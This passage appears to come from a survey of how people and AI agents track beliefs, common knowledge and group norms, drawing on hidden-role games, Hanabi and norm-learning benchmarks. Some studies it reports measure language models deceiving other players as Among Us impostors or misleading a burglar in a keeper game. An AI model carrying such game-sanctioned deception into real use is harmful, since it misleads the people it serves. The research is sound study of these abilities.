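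*Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2025) proves a precise version of this point for choices that nobody announces. A *strategy* here is a plan that specifies a move for every course the game might take. In the paper's example, one agent starts with the number 0 and another with 1, and they tell each other these numbers over a reliable channel. The first agent then chooses one of the two numbers by a strategy of always taking the smaller, but doesn't announce her choice. By the theorem, her choice is common knowledge between them if and only if her strategy is.

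The proof shows, level by level, that each missing level of knowledge about the strategy removes the same level of knowledge about the choice. If the second agent doesn't know the strategy, he can't rule out that the first agent took the larger number. If he knows the strategy but she doesn't know that he does, she can't be sure that he knows her choice.

The theorem covers only this two-agent case, and an announcement would make the choice common knowledge without any shared strategy. The Resistance falls between these cases. The players see that somebody played a failure card, but the leader has shuffled the cards, so they need the rules and what they expect spies to do to work out who might have played it.

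### Conventions that the rulebook leaves out

Hanabi, a cooperative card game, shows how much players can add to the written rules. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees everyone's hand except their own. Together they try to build a stack in each of five colours, from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. The rules allow only a limited number of hints about the colour or rank of another player's cards.

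Sierra Miranda and Studer analyse a tactic called the *finesse*. Suppose Ana sees that Ben holds a playable 1 and Cara holds the 2 that would follow it. Ana could tell Ben about his 1, but if she tells Cara about the 2 instead, Ben can reason that the hint would make sense only if he held the 1. He plays it and Cara then plays her 2, so a single hint gets both cards played.

The rules don't make Ana's hint to Cara a message to Ben. Sierra Miranda and Studer show that, in their model, Ben can draw the conclusion only if he knows Ana's strategy. Ana can be sure the tactic will work only if she also knows that he knows it. A tracker given only the complete rules would record that Cara has learned about her 2 but miss what Ben has learned.

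*Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) documents that programs that learn Hanabi by trial and error develop their own conventions. One group of expert programs scored an average of 22.96 with the partners they had trained with, but only 1.78 when paired with programs from separate training runs. A less skilled group scored 17.92 with familiar partners and 3.20 with unfamiliar ones. All the programs followed the same rules, so the scores fell because the programs used and read hints in incompatible ways.

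Mirakhor's own program, BEACON, sorts recorded games by the conventions the players seem to follow, trains a specialist in each convention, and then trains one player to cooperate with all the specialists. Thirty members of a board game club who were new to Hanabi played three games with each of three programs. They averaged 17.48 points with BEACON, 17.02 with an earlier program designed for unfamiliar partners, and 2.14 with SAD, a program that scores about 24 with copies of itself. BEACON's lead over the earlier program was not statistically significant. Still, the study is good evidence that a program can learn to work with strangers, and that its skill with familiar partners is a poor predictor of whether it can.

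### Agents with an explicit record of beliefs

The Werewolf Among Us dataset (Bolin Lai et al., 2023) records how players voted but not how sure they were. *AVCORP* (2026) records more detail for Avalon, a later version of The Resistance. In its traces, an investigator rates how suspicious each player is and infers what that player believes. If the suspicion is strong or extreme, the trace adds a second-order belief, for example that a suspect expects ambiguity to delay an accusation. These beliefs are the investigator's inferences, so they may differ from what the suspect thinks.

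Newer agents keep such records while they play. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) begins with a puzzle about five players, two of whom are evil. A team of Alice and Bob fails, and so does a team of Carol and Dave. Each failed team must contain an evil player, so Eve, who was on neither team, can't be evil. Versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters missed this. In the sample answer, every player has a 50% chance of being evil, which implies an average of 2.5 evil players when the puzzle specifies two.

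Their Avalon agent, GRAIL, divides the work between three components:

1. A *factor graph*, a network that links unknown quantities to the constraints and evidence that bear on them, enforces the rule that exactly two players are evil.
2. A small neural network trained on more than 100,000 online games estimates how likely each player is to be evil, given the teams, votes and results so far.
3. A language model reads the chat and judges whether suspicion of each player should rise, fall or stay the same.

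The first component supplies a rule, and the second learns how people tend to behave under the rules. This is close to the division in Bayes' theorem. However, a graph with only a separate estimate for each player and a limit on the total number of spies can't express Dan's conclusion. If Ana, Ben, Cara and Eve can each be a spy, the graph can't rule out Ana and Ben both being spies. It would need another factor for each mission that links the roles of the team members.

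Playing on the good side against four kinds of opponent, GRAIL won 75% of 80 games and the full-size DeepSeek-R1 won 71%, which is no real difference. The graph helped smaller models more. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and no input from the chat, GRAIL still won 75% of its games.

Rahimirad and colleagues also had three copies of GRAIL and one human play against two human opponents, who didn't know that any of the players were programs. GRAIL's side won 10 of 15 games, compared with 4 of 15 for OpenAI's o4-mini in the same role. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. GRAIL tracks only its own beliefs about the players' roles. It has no record of what Ana believes about Ben, so it couldn't detect that Dan had misread a rule.

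Speech is harder to turn into evidence than a failure card, because the rules don't limit what a player may say. In Werewolf, villagers try to identify and vote out a hidden group of wolves. For that game, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, use a formula that takes the speaker's credibility into account:

change in log-odds = weight of the event × direction of the evidence × credibility of its source

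The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)). An accusation with a weight of 1 towards guilt raises the probability of guilt from 0.50 to 0.73 if the accuser is fully credible, but only to 0.62 if the accuser is half as credible. The formula makes each change easy to trace, but the researchers chose the weights by hand, so the probabilities may not be accurate.

In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models make this adjustment by themselves. They collected 1,224 accusations and expressions of suspicion from Werewolf games between language models. Before each message, a model playing a villager rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (surely a villager) to +3 (surely a wolf). After the message, it reported how far each rating had shifted. They tested 40 model configurations, all open-weight, with 1 to 120 billion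 parameters.

When a model trusted the accuser, its suspicion of the accused rose by an average of 0.94 if the accuser was a villager and 0.96 if the accuser was a wolf. A model that already trusts a wolf has no reason to treat the wolf's accusation differently, although Yang and colleagues consider this a weakness. The clearer failure is that models with up to 4 billion parameters became more suspicious of the accused, by 0.30, even when they correctly took the accuser for a wolf. In the same situation, models with at least 30 billion parameters became slightly less suspicious of the accused, by 0.12, and more suspicious of the accuser, by 0.47. The larger models therefore used their existing beliefs about the speaker, as the formula requires.

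### Whether winners have accurate beliefs

An agent can win a hidden-role game with poor beliefs or lose with good ones. Mirakhor's AmongUs-X measures belief quality separately from game outcomes in a text version of the video game Among Us. Crewmates carry out tasks on a spaceship while one or two impostors secretly kill them. When someone finds a body or calls a meeting, the survivors discuss what they saw and vote on whom to eject. The study covers 21 models from seven families and 8,718 games.

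At every meeting, each surviving agent reports its beliefs before anyone speaks and again after the discussion, just before the vote. It gives a probability that each other player is an impostor and states how it intends to vote. The format doesn't require the probabilities to add up to the number of impostors, so a model's answers can contradict the rules. For open-weight models, the program also asks whether a given player is the impostor and compares the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as its next word.

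Two of the measures matter most here. *Detection skill* is 1 minus the average squared difference between an agent's probabilities and the truth. *Deceptive efficacy* is how much the crewmates' suspicion of an impostor falls during a discussion. Mirakhor compared both with ratings based on wins in games between different models:

| Role and measure | Correlation with win-rate rating | Range with two other rating methods |
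| --- | --- | --- |
| Crewmate: detection skill | 0.81 | 0.44 to 0.48 |
| Impostor: deceptive efficacy | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.19 |
| Impostor: progress and survival | 0.47 | 0.49 to 0.56 |

Crewmates with more accurate beliefs therefore tend to win more, though how closely the two are related depends on the rating method. An impostor's wins are a poor measure of how well it changes other players' beliefs. When models played against copies of themselves, crewmates of every model became more suspicious of the impostor, on average, after a discussion. Impostors won instead by killing efficiently and staying alive.

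The set-up probably contributed to this result. The simulator offers impostors three prepared lies to choose from, to prevent nonsensical play. It also checks claims about locations against its records and flags contradictions to the listeners, which makes lying harder than in an ordinary game. The results are therefore weak evidence that these models can't deceive.

Mirakhor also concludes that the stated beliefs are well *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that about 70% of the players given a 70% chance of being an impostor really are impostors. In games between different models, the average gap between stated probability and actual frequency was at most 0.018. But only 2% to 6% of the players judged in that data were impostors, so always giving the same low probability would do almost as well. That share is also strangely low for games with one or two impostors among five to seven players.

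When models played copies of themselves, the figure was a more plausible 30% or so, and the average gap for stated beliefs ranged from 0.017 for GPT-5.4 mini to 0.182 for Llama 3.1 8B. Mirakhor attributes the larger gaps to small samples, but each model made at least 2,500 predictions, so much of the error is probably real.

### Whether recorded beliefs guide play

An accurate record of beliefs may still have little influence on what an agent does. Gao and colleagues gave DeepSeek agents playing nine-player Werewolf an external record of how likely each player was to hold each role. The good side won 39.0% of 200 games with the record, compared with 20.5% of 200 matched games without it. Yet the agents' choices agreed with the record only about 21% of the time. A random choice among the other eight players would agree about one time in eight at the start of a game, and more often as players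 drop out.

Giving the record only to the wolves helped the good side more than giving it only to the good side, which makes it even less likely that the agents won by following the record. The agents without the record also had a prompt written to include one, with the contents removed, and this may have made them play worse. Gao and colleagues therefore report the higher win rate as an association and leave its cause open.

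A model's own stated beliefs can be a better guide to its decisions. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models 500 situations from Werewolf transcripts, along with cases from medicine and social science, and asked 16 questions about each. Three asked how likely something was, such as a certain player being the werewolf. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to vote that player out or accept a bet on their role. The researchers then tested whether a single number representing the model's degree of belief could predict its answers.

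For the most capable models, predictions based on a single stated probability ranked pairs of answers correctly 80% to 95% of the time across the three subjects. That probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models' stated probabilities were much less informative. These findings are compatible with the 21% figure, because Gao and colleagues measured whether agents followed a record that a separate program had written, whereas Smolin and Wilder asked whether models acted on their own beliefs.

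Their test used isolated questions, however, and a model's beliefs have more chances to change during a live game. When Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reasoned about the same situation several times, about half of the variation in their stated probabilities came from which line of reasoning they happened to follow. The belief a tracker gets from one run of a model may therefore differ from the belief behind the model's next move.

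### Written rules and house rules

Agents in these games usually start with a clear statement of the rules. The Werewolf prompt in *Game Arena* (2026), for instance, gives a model the rules, its role and its team's goal, followed by the state of the game, a log of earlier events and instructions for the current phase. Every player can then rely on the same rules without having to work them out from the conversation.

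Friends often change a game's rules and may not mention the change each time they play. Suppose Ana's group agreed last week to use the "Blind Spies" variant, in which the spies don't identify each other at the start. Ben, a spy, goes on a mission with Ana and sees a single failure card, which he knows he played. If spies always play failure, he can conclude that Ana is loyal, but his partner could be Cara, Dan or Eve. If it is Eve, a tracker using the standard rules would wrongly record that Ben knows she is a spy and that the two of them commonly believe it. It might then classify Ben's clumsy accusation of Eve as a planned deception.

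An assistant that joins such a group should ask which version the group is playing before it draws conclusions from the cards. It should also record who was there when the players agreed on the change, because a player who missed that conversation may still be using the old rule.

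## Learning a group's unstated norms

Players can usually tell a newcomer which version of a game they are playing, but they may find it harder to list their norms, because people often follow norms without putting them into words. Ana's friends, for example, have an unwritten custom that whoever leads a mission joins the team. A newcomer, human or machine, has to work out this custom from what the others do and how they react when someone breaks it.

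### What makes a pattern a norm

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, which usually show up as regular behaviour that sanctions keep in place. But regular behaviour alone doesn't make a norm. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society*, points out that she brushes her teeth whether or not she expects others to do the same. She therefore defines norms by expectations. A rule is a social norm in a group if enough members meet two conditions:

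1. They know the rule and the kind of situation it applies to.
2. They prefer to follow it, provided they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to.

The belief that enough others follow the rule is an *empirical expectation*, and the belief that enough others expect one to follow it is a *normative expectation*. Some people follow the rule only if they also believe that others might react to what they do. People differ in how many others they count as enough, so two members who have seen the same things may behave differently. These reactions, or sanctions, can be as mild as gossip, and Bicchieri allows that a group may not enforce a norm at all.

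On this definition, a norm can exist even when nobody is seen following it. Her example is a 1972 report on the Ik, a group of starving hunter-gatherers who mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer to help and leave them owing a favour. An observer counting returned favours would have found few, but the norm of returning favours explains why the Ik made repairs at night.

Bicchieri reserves the term "social norm" for rules that can conflict with self-interest, and treats fashions and conventions separately. The AI tests described below use "norm" more loosely, for example for a habit of giving short answers. A tracker has to learn both kinds, and for either kind it needs three separate records:

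- **The person's own attitude:** does Dan think that leaders should join their teams?
- **The person's belief about the group's attitude:** does Dan think that the others think so?
- **The actual pattern:** how often do leaders join, and what happens when they don't?

### Norms that most people privately reject

These records differ most under *pluralistic ignorance*, in which members of a group are collectively wrong about one another's attitudes. The hardest case for a tracker is one in which most members privately reject a norm they think the others accept.

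A 1972 study of Oregon landlords by Dawes shows how badly people can misjudge the attitudes of others in their group. As Bicchieri reports it, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only 50% of other landlords would. Some may have exaggerated their own tolerance, so the real gap may have been smaller. Still, the landlords' own attitudes would not have revealed what they expected of each other, and anyone relying on those expectations would have badly underestimated how many were willing.

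*A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), a review of this research, distinguishes two ways the error arises. In a large group, people see only some members, often the most outspoken. In a small group, they can see everyone but misread what they see. For example, students who are lost in a lecture keep quiet for fear of looking stupid, then assume the others are quiet because they understand.

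Dan makes the second mistake if he follows the leader custom only because he assumes that the others believe in it. A tracker that has only Dan's evidence is likely to make the same mistake. It can record that leaders join their teams and that the players seem to expect it, but it should leave each player's own attitude blank until there is separate evidence, such as a private complaint. The custom still counts as a norm under Bicchieri's definition, which depends on what people think the others expect.

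### Working out a rule from behaviour

Bayes' theorem can help a newcomer judge whether a norm exists. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after an event = odds before × P(event | norm) / P(event | no norm)

Suppose a newcomer initially thinks there is a 20% probability that this group expects leaders to join their teams, or odds of 0.25. This probability and those below are invented for the example.

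| Event | Probability if the norm exists | Probability if it doesn't | Newcomer's belief in the norm afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three leaders in a row join their teams | 0.95 each | 0.70 each | 0.38 |
| Dan leaves himself off his team | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Ana says, "Really, Dan?" | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.56 |

The first three leaders provide only weak evidence of a norm, because a loyal leader knows she is loyal and so has reason to include herself even without one. Behaviour that goes against someone's interests would be stronger evidence. Dan's choice nearly rules the norm out, but Ana's remark then makes it more likely than not. If nobody had said anything, the newcomer's belief in the norm would have fallen further, to 0.04.

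### Agents that assume a norm is shared

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built agents that apply this reasoning to 68 candidate rules. The agents live in a simulated world where they collect apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirty. Some rules are prohibitions, such as a ban on taking apples from someone else's territory. Others are obligations with a trigger and a deadline. For example, once the river is more than 30% dirty, agents in the cleaner role must clean it within 20 steps.

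To judge a rule ν, an agent asks how likely the others' actions would be if they knew the rule and planned around it:

P(action a | situation s, rule ν) ∝ exp(Q^ν(s, a))

Q^ν(s, a) is the total benefit that a planner who follows ν would expect from action a. Breaking the rule incurs a penalty, so actions that break it have a lower value and are less likely. The agent multiplies the action's probability by its previous belief in the rule and rescales the result. It does this for each rule as if no other rule existed.

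The agent also assumes that all the others know the norms for certain, so it doesn't have to work out what each of them believes. Keeping a single record for the group would have a similar effect. The assumption is wrong whenever the others are guessing too, and it doesn't allow for someone who obeys a norm but dislikes it.

In one experiment, a learner joined three experienced agents who followed five of the rules. After 300 steps, it had identified, on average, 83% of the real rules with at least 95% confidence. But only 32% of the rules it accepted at that confidence level were real. For example, the agents cleaned the river so regularly that the learner never saw anyone move while the river was more than 55% dirty, so it concluded that moving then was prohibited. It also accepted overlapping versions of the same rule, because it evaluated each rule separately and so didn't consider one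 less likely when another already explained the behavior.

The learner made the opposite error with a farmer's duty to pay a cleaner in apples. Farmers had to chase the cleaner in order to pay, which made the duty hard to fulfil. The learner's average confidence in the rule was only 0.4, because it often treated a failure to pay as evidence that the rule didn't exist.

Assuming that a norm is shared can also help it persist. A newcomer sees others complying, concludes that there is a norm and complies too, which gives the next newcomer someone to learn from. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested this by replacing each agent with a novice after a fixed lifespan. A ban on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations tied to a role faded even when they lived for 600. A novice had only one other agent in the same role to learn from, and agents often dropped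 an obligation halfway through because they chose again every ten steps which possible norms to follow.

Three agents that started with no established norms still converged on some. Each occasionally followed a rule it thought might exist, and the others took this as evidence that it did. Many of the resulting norms served no purpose. An assistant that acts on a mistaken guess could mislead a group in the same way. The agents had a built-in desire to comply and faced no sanctions, so the experiments show how norms can persist among willing agents but not how people enforce them.

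### Picking up the norms of a group chat

Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether language models can learn norms from conversation. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) places the model in a chat whose members sanction its mistakes. *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026), published a month later, shows the model a finished transcript and has it write one reply. The papers share two authors and much of their text, and both use Gemini models to judge replies, so they are not independent evidence. But neither benchmark replaces the other, and *LoSoNA* lists reacting to sanctions, which *SCENE* had already tested, as future work.

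LoSoNA has 38 scenarios covering 22 norms, such as answering yes-or-no questions with only "yes" or "no", or responding to bad news with practical questions instead of sympathy. Each transcript contains two or three examples of the norm among ordinary messages, and the last message calls for a reply that must either follow or break the norm. LoSoNA includes only scenarios where Gemini 3 Pro Preview broke the norm when it hadn't seen the examples. The scores below, from June 2026, show how often at least two of a model's three replies followed the norm.

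| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt mentioning a possible local pattern or norm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8% | 84.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4% | 81.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.9% | 36.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.1% | 31.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 36.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 23.7% | 23.7% |

The hint doesn't name the norm, so Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 could evidently find it in the transcript, but the ordinary prompt gave them no reason to look for it or follow it. A more explicit prompt, which told models to find similar earlier messages and imitate the replies, produced nearly perfect scores. A model may also recognise a norm and decline to follow it. For example, one of LoSoNA's norms is to greet bad news with sarcastic enthusiasm, and an assistant could reasonably choose to be kind instead.

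With only 38 scenarios, small differences between models mean little. The true rates may also be somewhat higher, because a human auditor who checked 100 replies found that 38% followed the norm, while the judge had passed only 29%. Rescoring with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge didn't change the overall pattern.

In SCENE, the other members of the chat are copies of Gemini 3 Flash that follow a hidden norm. If the model under test breaks the norm, they respond with one of six sanctions, including disapproving emoji, an explicit rebuke and mocking imitation. Each of the six models tested took part in 1,000 chats of up to eight turns. *Repair* means the model apologised, took back what it had said or changed its manner within three turns of a sanction.

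| Model (May 2026) | Repair after a sanction | Correlation between earlier examples and later breaches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.3% | −0.334 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.7% | −0.243 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.9% | −0.045 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 65.7% | −0.035 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.3% | −0.020 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 57.6% | 0.007 |

Models repaired 80.4% of breaches after an explicit rebuke but only 61.4% after mockery, which is easier to mistake for friendly joking. The repairs show that models notice disapproval, but they may apologize without having identified the norm.

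The last column is meant to measure that. A negative number means that the more examples of the norm a model had seen before its first breach, the less often it broke the norm afterwards. Jacniacki and Bilski take this as evidence that the two strongest models learned from the examples. But a model that finds a norm easy will tend to break it late, after seeing more examples, and seldom break it again. This would produce a negative correlation even if the model had learned nothing from the examples.

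SCENE's norms come in opposing pairs, which helps reveal the models' default styles. On average, the models followed the norm 99.3% of the time when a group used informal address and 64.3% when it used formal address. A high score on a single norm may therefore mean only that the group's preference matches the model's usual style.

### Fifty arbitrary rules

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the influence of such habits by using norms that no model could know in advance. A newcomer joins five to nine other agents in a simulated café and has to run errands, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. One of 50 hidden norms applies. It might forbid one of the doors, allow movement only on even-numbered turns or require a zigzag queue. Anyone who breaks the norm gets a red X that everyone can see.

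The model spends 200 steps in the café and writes down what it thinks the norm is. With this written belief fixed, it then does two new errands, one in the same café and one in a place it hasn't seen. It succeeds if it finishes both without violating the norm. The shortest route always breaks the norm, so a model can't succeed by luck.

| Model | Success in the same café | Success in a new place |
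| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |

Four smaller open models scored 4% or less. The last row shows that GPT-5.6 Sol could usually follow a norm once it had the norm, so its main difficulty was finding it. People reached 88.0%, but this counts only the best result for each of 25 norms, so it shows the task is possible but doesn't measure how well people usually do.

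The models learned mostly from their own mistakes. NormGym marks every violation with a red X, so a single unmarked move that breaks a supposed rule disproves it. At one point GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must keep their distance from members of other social groups. It saw other agents make 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without getting a red X, but gave up the belief only when it got a red X itself.

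The set-up may have contributed to this weakness. In Li and colleagues' description, the model's notes on past steps include where the other agents were and whether the model itself was sanctioned, but not whether the others were. Training a small model on related tasks raised its success on new norms from 0% to 13.7% at best, but did not make it noticeably better at learning from others.

The models' written beliefs were less accurate than their behaviour. Li and colleagues split each final belief into separate rules and had GPT-5.6 Sol compare them with the real norm. Thirty-four percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's own rules were correct or partly correct. Claude Opus 5 did better at the errands but wrote more rules, and 43% of them were *spurious*, meaning neither stated nor implied by the norm. In one case it correctly described a bent queue, then added a required exit route and areas to avoid.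 Following an unnecessary rule does no harm in the café as long as the model can still finish its errands, but in a belief tracker the same rule would be a false record of what people expect of each other.

### What a reaction leaves open

In NormGym, a red X always means that someone has broken the one norm in force, but it doesn't identify the norm. A reaction in a real group is more ambiguous. Suppose Dan left himself off the team and also gave no reason for his choice. Ana's "Really, Dan?" fits both a norm that leaders join their teams and a norm that leaders explain themselves. If the remark is equally likely under both, it makes both more probable without favouring either. The tracker should keep both norms as candidates until a leader breaks only one of them, or it can ask Ana what she meant.

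Silence is even harder to interpret. In one of SCENE's six sanctions, nobody responds to the breach and the chat continues. To the model, this looks the same as a group that didn't notice or didn't mind. Jacniacki and Bilski's judge was given the norm, unlike the model being tested, and it found a sanction in over 99% of the chats where the model had broken the norm. Unless the simulated members spoke up when they were meant to say nothing, the judge must have counted silence as disapproval.

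Members may also follow different norms. If Ana, Ben and Cara expect leaders to join but Dan and Eve don't, a single entry for all five players will be wrong about someone. Some NormGym norms depend on the agent's social group, such as one that assigns each group its own door. These norms all belong to one family, on which Claude Opus 5 had its lowest score, 30.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.5% there, above its average, so the results don't show that such norms are harder for models in general.

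All three benchmarks keep the norm fixed, but real groups change their norms. In the leader example, after 20 leaders in a row have joined their teams, the newcomer is 99% sure of the norm. If the next three leaders stay off without comment, those choices alone lower this to 34%. The newcomer would conclude that there had probably never been a norm, when the group may have dropped it. A tracker should therefore date its evidence and consider whether the norm has changed.

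Private attitudes can change without changing a norm, because people also have to notice that others have changed their minds. According to *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, this is why norms can outlast support for them. The mismatch between actual and perceived attitudes can end when people learn what others think, or when they adopt the attitude they had wrongly attributed to others. Bruner and Muldoon, in *Revising Rules, Shifting Schemas*, argue that Bicchieri's theory still needs a clearer account of how norms change, and propose a formal model that relates rules to the *schemas* through which people interpret situations.

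### Talk that changes the norms

People can change the norms of a conversation by talking. David Lewis compared a conversation to a baseball game with a scoreboard, where each move affects what counts as correct play next. In *Conversational Exercitives*, Mary Kate McGowan argues that speakers sometimes change what is permissible without saying so. This can happen without the speaker intending it or the listeners noticing.

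Popa-Wyatt and Wyatt (2024), in *Games, Norms, and Utterances*, give an example from the film *In the Heat of the Night*. A police chief in the American South is questioning Mr Tibbs, a Black murder suspect, about his income when Tibbs says that he is a police officer. His reply answers the question, but it also brings in the norms for how police officers treat each other. In their account, this direct effect ends with the conversation. The change lasts only if people leave with different beliefs about someone's role and later act on them. Popa-Wyatt and Wyatt acknowledge that their theory is incomplete, partly because it doesn't yet explain how speakers choose a remark for its effect on norms much later.

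A tracker needs to record which conversations each norm applies to. Suppose Ana's friends usually meet bad news with jokes, but tonight she opens the chat with a long, serious message about her father's illness. Jokes are now out of place, although nobody has said so. The tracker should record the new expectation for this conversation, and revise its record of the group's usual habits only if the group starts treating other bad news seriously too.

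## Choosing words for listeners who know different things

A record of who knows what is useful to an assistant only if it changes what the assistant says. Suppose Ana wants to post a reminder in the games chat after the six messages described earlier. Everyone knows the evening has moved to Saturday, but Cara doesn't know the starting time and Dan doesn't know that Cara is bringing the cards. Ana could give everyone both missing details in one message: "Saturday at seven, and Cara has the cards." She could write for Cara alone: "Cara, we start at seven." Or she could address Cara and Dan in turn, which takes longer but tells each of them exactly what they don't know.

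Psychologists use the term *audience design* for the way speakers adjust their words to what a listener knows. It is harder with several listeners, because a message that is clear to one may bore or confuse another.

### Speakers with knowledgeable and naive listeners

Yoon's (2016) dissertation, *Mechanisms of Conversation*, tested how people choose words for listeners who know different things. A *director* and a *matcher* saw the same 16 abstract shapes in different orders, and the director described each shape so that the matcher could arrange them in the same order. Over four rounds, pairs settled on short labels such as "the swan 3D chair", and descriptions shrank from about 14 words to 5. They went back up to 13 when a new matcher took over.

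In the first experiment, 20 directors each sorted the shapes four times with one matcher and once with another. Each director then sat with both matchers, and the director's screen showed which one to instruct on each turn. Directors used more words for the matcher who had practiced once than for the one who had practiced four times, but only if they had worked with the other matcher in between. Switching between the two from turn to turn caused no measurable difficulty.

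In the second experiment, the director addressed both matchers at once. One had practised the labels for five rounds and the other had never heard them. The director could *aim low* to suit the naive matcher, *aim high* to suit the knowledgeable one, or *combine* their needs. Yoon measured how long the descriptions were, how often they were disfluent (for example, because they began with "um" or the director added to them), and how often the director changed the established label.

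| Who the director addressed | Disfluent descriptions | Changed labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledgeable matcher only | 22.6% | 20.0% |
| Both matchers | 75.9% | 59.1% |
| Naive matcher only | 74.9% | 72.4% |

Descriptions for both matchers were as long as those for the naive matcher alone. *Aim Low* (Yoon and Brown-Schmidt, 2018) concludes that speakers design what they say for the least knowledgeable person they are addressing. The last column suggests that the knowledgeable matcher still had some influence.

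A matcher who was in the room but not addressed had no effect on the director's descriptions. This is a little surprising, since under the theory described in *Do You Know What I Know?*, side participants share responsibility for following a conversation. But the director had no reason to help the unaddressed matcher, who only had to press a key when the other matcher had finished. In a group chat, side participants often need the information too.

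In larger groups, speakers no longer simply tailored their descriptions to the least knowledgeable listener. With two knowledgeable matchers and one naive one, 56.2% of descriptions were disfluent, compared with 65.1% for one knowledgeable matcher and two naive ones, and 70.9% for a naive matcher alone. Descriptions were also shorter when most matchers knew the labels. In groups of four matchers, descriptions were also significantly shorter when only one matcher was naive than when more were.

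Directors had practised the labels more in the groups with more knowledgeable matchers, and this practice could also have shortened their descriptions. But a director's first descriptions for a second matcher were about as long as those for the first, so practice alone probably doesn't explain the difference. *Audience Design in Multiparty Conversation* (2019) concludes that speakers can keep track of what up to four partners know and choose words that suit the group's combined knowledge.

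In a final experiment, directors gave their longest descriptions when the naive matcher had an easy display, with one abstract shape among everyday objects, and the knowledgeable matcher had to tell familiar shapes from similar new ones. Yoon and Brown-Schmidt (2019) argue in *Contextual Integration in Multiparty Audience Design* that speakers combine their listeners' perspectives, but this result could also mean that speakers simply help whoever has the hardest task. The results from larger groups are better evidence for combining, because the naive matcher's task there was equally hard whoever else was listening.

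Some of the adjustment may also have come from the listeners, who were free to ask questions. *Audience Design through Social Interaction during Group Discussion* describes experiments intended to separate what speakers plan from what emerges through such interaction.

An assistant could start by aiming low, or writing for the least informed reader, since the others can skim a few words they don't need. But in these experiments, one matcher always knew at least as much as the other, whereas Cara and Dan each know something the other doesn't. Neither is the least informed, so the assistant has to explain anything important that either of them doesn't know.

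### Turning two estimates into a constraint

*BEDA* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formal way to connect belief estimates to word choice. Its system talks to one partner and uses two estimators. One estimates whether a statement is true, which gives the system's own belief, and the other estimates whether the partner knows it.

Let A be the speaker, B the listener, E a statement and K_B E the statement that B knows E. P_A is the probability A gives to something, and ε is a small margin of doubt. The system can perform two kinds of act:

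- **Alignment:** P_A(E) ≥ 1 − ε and P_A(K_B E) ≥ 1 − ε. A is confident that E is true and that B knows it.
- **Adversarial:** P_A(E) ≥ 1 − ε and P_A(¬K_B E) ≥ 1 − ε. A is confident that E is true and that B doesn't know it.

The names are misleading, because Ana performs an adversarial act by this definition when she helpfully tells Dan that Cara is bringing the cards. An alignment act can remind Dan of the new date or build on it, but it can't tell him anything he doesn't already know. The definitions classify information by who has it, so a system has to identify the speaker's purpose some other way.

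The system produces a message in four steps:

1. It starts with a list of statements that might matter, which the researchers supply.
2. Two small BERT classifiers read the conversation and estimate, for each statement, whether it is true and whether the partner knows it.
3. The program keeps only the statements that satisfy the conditions for the chosen act and treats them as equally good candidates.
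4. A language model, which needs no further training, writes a message based on what remains.

The system looks for the message u and the statement E that maximise π(u | E, C), where E must pass step 3 and C is the conversation and task. Here π is the probability that the language model assigns to u given E and C.

Li and colleagues tested adversarial acts in a game where a keeper tries to steer a burglar towards the wrong container. They tested alignment acts in MutualFriend, the friend-finding task Qiu and colleagues had used to test MindDial. The success rates in the table are averages over all the language models tested on each task.

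| Task | No belief estimates | Random estimates | BEDA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeper misleads the burglar (seven models) | 56.9% | 58.8% | 68.3% |
| Players find the mutual friend (five models) | 48.7% | 35.9% | 58.0% |

The random estimates serve as a control, showing that the improvement comes from fairly accurate beliefs and not just from adding a selection step. The classifiers were right 89.0% of the time in the burglar game and 90.1% in MutualFriend.

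How the system uses its estimates seems to matter as well. MindDial puts all its belief estimates into the prompt. With GPT-4, it found the friend in 76.0% of games, hardly better than the 75.1% with random estimates, while BEDA reached 82.5%. Much of BEDA's average gain on this task comes from GPT-3.5, though, an old model that improved from 10.7% to 41.1%. The other four models gained only 4 points on average, and one got slightly worse.

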